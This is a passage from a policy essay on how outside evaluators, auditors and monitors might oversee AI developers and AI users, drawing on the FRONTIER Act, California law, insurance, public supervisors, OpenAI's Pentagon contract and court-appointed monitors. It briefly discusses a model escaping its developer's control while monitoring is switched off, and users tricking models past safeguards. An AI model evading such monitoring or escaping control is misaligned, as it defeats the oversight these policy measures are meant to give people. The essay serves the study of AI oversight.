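On the Thursday evening, an evaluator with these powers could insist on seeing the logs. Stopping the restart would be much harder, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model escaping its developer's control could cause this much harm, but a night without monitoring would seldom be enough to show that the model was about to escape.

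The verifier would more likely decide that its last favourable report no longer held. It would then have seven days to submit a new report, the company seven days to respond, and the verifier another seven to judge the response. The run might be over by then. Even the 72-hour limit starts only once the verifier has reached its conclusion, so its leaders could argue for a week beforehand without missing the deadline.

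Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to press companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. That change would help more in the Thursday evening case than a senior evaluator would. Letting verifiers choose and improve their own methods has a clear advantage in a field that changes this fast, because Congress would otherwise have to write detailed technical standards into law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this point in the bill's defence.

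The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was reportedly rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones. Her party takes control of both houses in January. OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News).

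### California's voluntary version

California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary official status for verification organisations. AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws to register, and bans unregistered auditors from this work from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a company's main incentive to commission an audit is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit is relevant to the case but does not settle it. The auditor's access would presumably still depend on the contract.

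Nine days later, Newsom issued an order that brought forward several deadlines. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. He also asked for advice on whether the state should require leading developers to embed a verification organisation on site for regular audits, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Another idea under study is an emergency shut-off for the most advanced models. A verifier would regularly check that the switch worked, but that role would not include permission to use it. The advice was due by 16 November.

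If California made embedding compulsory, federal law might block the requirement. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in third-party auditing and verification. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict, so a stricter Californian rule might survive.

### Who chooses the referee?

Under most of these plans, the developer would choose and pay the organisation that judges it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that this gives verifiers a financial reason to relax their standards. The same criticism applies to a pilot in Connecticut, where the state may approve up to five verification organisations whose certificates would help companies in court. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides some support for the objection,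 although it changed more than who chose and paid the auditors.

The best reply is that a lenient verifier could lose its licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short of the required level of safety, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An honest verifier would therefore have a strong reason to put its concerns in writing. The Commerce Department would also write rules on conflicts of interest and require verifiers to disclose their funding.

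That threat works only if someone can tell that a verifier was wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem, because tests that measure what assessors want to know are very hard to design. The department might learn only after an accident that a verifier was careless. Even then, the verifier might lose little money, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

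The institute would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged the danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would want an inspector who found problems. The insurer would be the inspector's principal. The inspector could demand whatever the policy required, and if the law banned training without insurance, the insurer could threaten to withdraw cover. The developer could still look for a more lenient insurer, but an insurer that ignored a danger to win the business would be risking its own capital.

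A catastrophe could cost more than the insurer owns, and the insurer would have no financial stake in preventing losses beyond that amount. It would also have few past losses to base its prices on. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests they are reluctant to cover them. A simpler remedy might be to keep the licensed verifiers but have the Commerce Department assign them and pay them from a levy on all the large developers. This would copy the main features of the Gujarat reform, though the department would have few verifiers to choose from.

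### A public supervisor

A government supervisor would avoid this problem, because the developer would neither choose nor pay the supervisor. Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Public servants would receive regular reports, interview staff at any level and observe internal meetings. They could begin by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

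A supervisor who heard the engineer's remark could warn the head of training that restarting without monitoring might put the company's licence at risk. She would probably have to phone her agency before making the threat official, as bank examiners do. But the head of training would know the agency could carry it out.

Discretion makes supervisors effective, but it can also make them arbitrary. Wills acknowledges that companies may not know how to comply, that overzealous supervisors could block useful work, and that hackers may target supervisors for the secrets they hold. The shortage of government experts that Leicht describes is a problem here too. Wills argues that an agency that can't match industry salaries can instead offer talented people the chance to make important decisions.

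Apart from emergencies, a broad mandate might also help with recruitment. A gifted engineer might accept a lower salary for a job that lets her make decisions, but probably not for one in which she only passes on messages. This is only a suggestion, and good engineers may care more about interesting technical work than about authority.

### How much must an auditor see?

A legal right to enter the building does not determine how much an auditor must see before others can rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

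| Level | What auditors could establish | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best practice in January 2026, and the recommended minimum for leading AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
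| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Access should grow with the level of assurance and the scope of the audit. It could include the model's internals, the training process, the use of computing power, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material only to certain team members, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's placement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. Apollo's placement at OpenAI has elements of AAL-1, because the attestation rule makes Apollo rely partly on OpenAI's word.

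Brundage and colleagues set qualifications mainly for the auditing organisation. It needs deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, and can bring in subcontractors to fill gaps. It should disclose its financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period. An accreditation programme would offer several tiers of certificate, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more auditing, contributed to the paper.

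One of its recommendations could help on the Thursday evening, no matter who is on duty. Each audit would list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse automatically if one of its assumptions stopped being true. If METR's last report had assumed that monitoring was always on during training, switching the monitoring off would cancel the favourable finding without anyone at METR having to decide. The company could still restart the run, but without a valid audit, which would matter a great deal if a regulator or insurer required one.

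### Who has to sign?

None of these proposals sets a minimum grade or number of years' experience for the people it would send into a company. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because a verifier applying for a licence would have to describe its assessors' technical qualifications, so the Commerce Department could turn down an applicant whose team was too inexperienced. The verifier's "lead assessment partner", or an equivalent official, would sign each regular report and certify that the report was accurate and that the verifier was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. The same person would sign the verifier's opinion on whether the company's response was adequate. The company would have to give the department that partner's name and telephone number.

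The partner does not have to work at the company, so a junior team could do the daily work while a senior person elsewhere took responsibility for it. Under another part of the bill, a separate annual audit would examine whether the developer had given its own senior staff the power to carry out its safety framework.

California's AB 1405 requires each covered audit report to include a signed and dated compliance statement. It also bars auditors from assigning anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of that audit. An evaluator who had just left Anthropic's safety team might have to wait a year before auditing that team's work.

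| Source of power | Principal | What the person inside could demand | Who could stop a training run | Rule on rank or signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's contract | Evaluator organisation | Whatever the contract allows | The host | None reported |
| White House accord | Outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | The host, including its board | None |
| Leicht's phone calls | Evaluator organisation, with government backing | Logs, internal chat, talks with executives | The host, under pressure from an official | None |
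| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed verifier | Unredacted records, systems and staff interviews | The commerce secretary | Lead partner signs |
| California's laws | Registered auditor or approved verifier | Probably whatever the contract allows | The host | Signed statement and 12-month rule |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Whatever the policy requires | The insurer, indirectly, by withdrawing cover | None |
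| Wills's supervisor | Public agency | Documents, interviews, access to meetings | The agency, through its licensing powers | None |

Deciding at night that a danger is imminent is a different job from signing a report every six months. The FRONTIER Act says that the verification organisation must make that decision, but not who may make it on the organisation's behalf. A verifier could require a vote of its partners or leave the decision to the evaluator on duty. The Commerce Department could ask each licence applicant to name the people who can decide at night and show how quickly its evaluators inside the AI company can reach one of them.

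## What changes when the host uses AI rather than builds it?

The FRONTIER Act would send verifiers only to the largest AI developers. But an army or a retail chain can do harm with a model that works as its developer intended, for instance by tracking people it has no right to track. A monitor inside such an organization needs to know what the staff ask the model to do and how they act on its answers. The developer's training records won't show much about either.

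There is little evidence on outside monitors at companies that use AI, and none of it compares senior monitors with junior ones. The nearest examples are AI companies' employees who work with customers, and the outsiders whom courts and regulators impose on companies that break the law.

### OpenAI's people at the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hours earlier, the department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists similar bans and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

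The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", within certain limits. The models run only in the cloud, which the company says rules out their use in fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, which includes software that checks how people use the models. It provides engineers with security clearances to help the department, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

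In its account, OpenAI does not explain what being in the loop involves. It does not say how many researchers are in the loop, how senior they are, whether they see individual requests, or whether they may refuse to help with one. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, but its executives would presumably make that decision.

According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), Sam Altman told his staff in early March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the department would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. OpenAI's people therefore seem closer to exchange officers, who work as part of the host's team, than to liaison officers, who speak for their own commander.

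Some suppliers may have no one present where their AI is used. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through a system built by Palantir, another contractor. Tillipman points out that in such cases the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model.

### Blocking a request overnight

Unlike METR at Anthropic, OpenAI may be able to stop a particular use of its model at the Pentagon without anyone's permission, because it controls the software around the model.

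Suppose a cleared OpenAI researcher hears one evening that military analysts will start feeding a purchased file of Americans' phone locations into the model the next morning. The contract bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. The analysts' lawyer says they are looking for a foreign agent and that any Americans in the results are incidental. The researcher can't settle that argument, however senior he is. He can phone OpenAI, and if a colleague with the right clearance answers, that colleague might have the software block such requests before morning.

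Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, asks which term of the contract would prevail if the software blocked something the department considered lawful. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders can't tell. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told the department in January to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the department would say the software could not block such a use. The ban on surveillance also covers only "intentional" use, and that limit may be enough for the analysts' lawyer to win the argument.

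Terminating the contract is a much clumsier remedy because it would withdraw the technology from everyone and come after the analysts had run their search. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and may be compensated months or years later. Termination may also be impossible in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A junior researcher who could have one kind of request blocked for twelve hours might therefore achieve more than an executive who could cancel the whole contract.

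The researcher would still have to raise the matter with officers who may be much older than he is, which is probably hard, judging by the young auditors who avoided questioning an experienced controller. If the software already blocks bulk searches of Americans' locations, he doesn't need to raise it.

### Critics and defenders of the agreement

Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* concedes that having engineers work with the Pentagon arguably shows OpenAI more of how the military uses its models than Anthropic would have seen, but doubts that this is enough. Users can often trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute reported doing so with every system they tested. The article also questions whether OpenAI would refuse a demand from a department that had just punished a rival for refusing.

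Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, accepted that the company could not stop an agency from buying commercial data, but said the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition of use. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the department had not asked for help with bulk data on Americans and that the agreement did not allow it. When Transformer pressed them, neither could point to the clause. OpenAI announced explicit wording on purchased data on 2 March, after a public backlash.

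Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports another objection, that OpenAI's contract relies on laws and Defense Department policies the government could change. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, defended the agreement as the same compromise the department had offered Anthropic.

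OpenAI's best argument is that its people and software can catch things that a written usage policy can't. That is plausible, but it depends on what those people may see, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, and on what the company does when they report a problem.

### When the principal is also the seller

A METR evaluator who calls the office for support reaches colleagues who don't work alongside the host's engineers, whereas an OpenAI researcher monitoring a department that buys from OpenAI reaches a company that wants to sell it more. OpenAI may want its researcher to go easy on the customer, so the monitoring could be weakened without anyone at OpenAI being captured in the usual sense. Sending a more senior person could make this worse if that person is also responsible for the account, as an Accenture partner might be.

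The Pentagon, as a customer, has pressed OpenAI for fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The document would expand a 2025 prototype deal worth up to $200 million over two years and includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later.

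If OpenAI's account is right, it is some evidence that a supplier can say no to the Pentagon. But an engineer working beside the officers who want an answer may lack the time and the lawyers that OpenAI's negotiators had.

The business has grown since then. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August. In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the Army two months earlier, to advise governments and companies on using AI for national security. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who sees the appointment as part of an effort to strengthen OpenAI's government business. Driscoll could probably reach a general faster than any safety researcher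 could, but his job is to help the military use AI, so his standing with the military does little for oversight.

Competition adds to the pressure. Altman told his staff he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to say to the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

A supplier can also lose business by being too accommodating. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI amended its terms within days. But such pressure works only when the public knows what is happening, and most of what a cleared researcher sees will stay secret.

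OpenAI could reduce the conflict by having its cleared researchers report to someone with no responsibility for sales. It could also log each request that its software blocked and each block that someone later removed, and show the log to the department's inspector general, who would have no stake in the contract.

### How prosecutors choose a monitor

The US Justice Department sometimes settles a criminal case on condition that the company accepts an independent monitor, often a senior lawyer or former official. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the procedure for the department's Criminal Division. The company nominates three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview the candidates, may ask for other names, and recommend one person to a committee that includes an ethics official. The head of the division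 then reviews the choice, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve it.

The company pays the monitor, but the department caps the hourly rate and must approve a cost estimate before each phase of work. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors meet at least twice a year, partly to stop the monitor from overreaching. Candidates can't have worked for the company in the previous two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years afterwards, which is twice as long as the wait for senior bank examiners.

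Prosecutors consider a candidate's reputation, honours, previous monitoring work and expertise in the subject. These criteria favour senior people, although the memo sets no minimum rank. Prosecutors also consider whether candidates have the resources to do the job, and the memo uses "monitor" to mean the whole team.

Few companies now get a monitor. Galeotti told prosecutors to impose one only when the benefits outweigh the cost and disruption. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says that a policy the Justice Department announced in March 2026 rules out monitors for companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the policy applies to every division except antitrust. Mondaq's *Building trust from day one* predicts that the number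 of new monitorships will stay very low. A company that committed a crime with an AI system would therefore be unlikely to get a monitor, especially if it reported the crime and fully cooperated.

### Michael Bromwich at Apple

Apple's monitor came from a civil antitrust case. Cote (2015) recounts in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al* that, at a trial in 2013, the government showed that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Denise Cote, the judge, ordered Apple to improve its antitrust policies and training, and to accept an outside monitor who would review them. Owen (2026) argues in *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* that the newer criminal guidance won't affect civil antitrust cases like this one, though Owen's firm sells monitoring services.

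The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple proposed Michael Bromwich, and Cote appointed him on 16 October. Apple could object to candidates but could not propose one without the plaintiffs' agreement. Bromwich was among the most senior monitors Cote could have appointed. He was a former inspector general of the Justice Department, and an antitrust specialist assisted him, according to Courthouse News.

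The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), describes what happened next. Bromwich was to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. Apple took this to mean he should wait until January. But Bromwich had understood from private conversations with Cote that he should "get off to a fast start", and within six days he asked to interview members of Apple's board.

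Apple's lawyers objected to the timing and scope of Bromwich's inquiries. By the sixteenth day, he was accusing the company of stalling. On 1 November he wrote directly to Tim Cook, the chief executive, and to Apple's general counsel, because he thought Apple was using its outside lawyers as a shield. Three weeks later he complained to Cook and the board about the company's "confrontational and obstructionist approach". In December he told one director that a monitor needed to "crawl into a company", and urged the director to stay in direct contact with the monitoring team.

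Apple and Bromwich also fought over his fees. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15 per cent administrative fee, and $1,025 for an antitrust lawyer to supply expertise he lacked. He billed $138,432 for the first two weeks, the equivalent of about 109 hours at his own rate. Apple argued that an hourly fee gave him a reason to start early and do more than the job required. Bromwich replied that the government would approve his fees and that Apple had no say in them. They later appear to have agreed on $1,000 an hour through mediation.

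When Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship, Bromwich gave a sworn statement about his difficulties, and the government filed that statement with its own arguments against Apple. Apple then asked Cote to remove Bromwich for bias. She refused in January 2014, but confirmed that Apple's staff could have lawyers with them in interviews.

In February an appeal panel also declined to suspend the monitorship, but it accepted a narrow reading of Bromwich's mandate, which the government had conceded. He could assess Apple's compliance programme and how the company explained it to staff, but he could not investigate whether anyone was breaking the law. He could request documents and interviews only on matters relevant to his task.

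On 28 May 2015, the Second Circuit upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich, but the judges thought he should not have filed his statement through one side in the case. They also called the fee arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". They didn't decide whether his rate was too high, because any replacement would also have charged a fee.

Jesse Furman, one of the three judges, agreed with the result but put much of the blame on Apple. Cote had set up a procedure under which Apple could take a complaint to the government within ten days, and then to her if they couldn't resolve it. Apple largely ignored this procedure, and didn't ask her about the 90-day wait until it was nearly over. Furman wrote that she dealt promptly with the complaints that did reach her.

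### Did his standing get him in?

Bromwich's earlier assignments all came from settlements that the companies had accepted, and he told the court that none of those companies had hired outside lawyers to deal with him. He was just as eminent when he arrived at Apple, which was appealing the verdict and didn't want him. So the host's consent seems to have mattered more than his standing, though the companies that settled may have differed from Apple in other ways.

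The court order did more than the monitor's reputation to get him access at Apple. He was interviewing directors by early December, seven weeks after his appointment, and Apple could not simply remove him. But the order also limited what he could ask, and only judges could settle disagreements about those limits.

His seniority may even have made the dispute worse. He expected the cooperation he had received elsewhere, he was confident enough to write to the board within weeks, and he was expensive. A more junior monitor might have checked with the court before approaching the directors. That would have delayed the review by a few days, which hardly mattered when the subject was training materials.

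An AI company that has invited evaluators in is more like Bromwich's earlier hosts than like Apple. It could become more like Apple after a damaging report, and its agreement with the evaluators should account for that. It would help to write down in advance when interviews may start, whether lawyers may attend, and who will settle disputes. A ten-day wait would be far too long on the Thursday evening.

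### Who checked Rite Aid's AI?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, of using facial recognition unfairly and failing to protect customers' data. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) barred the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and required it to hire an independent assessor, whom an FTC official could approve or reject. At first glance, the order looks like the missing example of an outside assessor overseeing a company's use of AI.

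But the assessor was responsible only for the company's information security, such as passwords, encryption and responses to data breaches. The first assessment would cover 180 days, and later ones would each cover two years, continuing for 20 years. The order did not require the assessor to work at the company between assessments.

The order required Rite Aid itself to monitor any other automated system that analysed customers' faces, voices or other physical traits for security. It had to appoint a qualified employee to run the monitoring. It also had to test each system for errors before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and check whether mistakes affected some groups more than others. It had to stop using a system if it lacked good evidence that the results were likely to be accurate. The board would receive a report every year, but no outsider had to repeat the tests.

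The terms for the security assessor were stricter than those for some of today's AI evaluators. Rite Aid had to hand over all relevant material unless it had a reasonable claim of legal privilege, and the assessor could not withhold documents from the FTC because they were confidential. The assessor also could not base any finding mainly on statements by Rite Aid's managers, whereas the attestation rule makes Apollo rely partly on statements by OpenAI.

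A future order could apply the same terms to the AI system itself. The assessor would need different technical experience, because someone who can tell whether a company encrypts its data may not be able to measure how often a camera mistakes one shopper for another. The assessor could repeat a sample of the company's accuracy tests without warning, as the engineers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. A competent junior tester could do most of that work, as long as the order provided access to the system and the regulator read the results.
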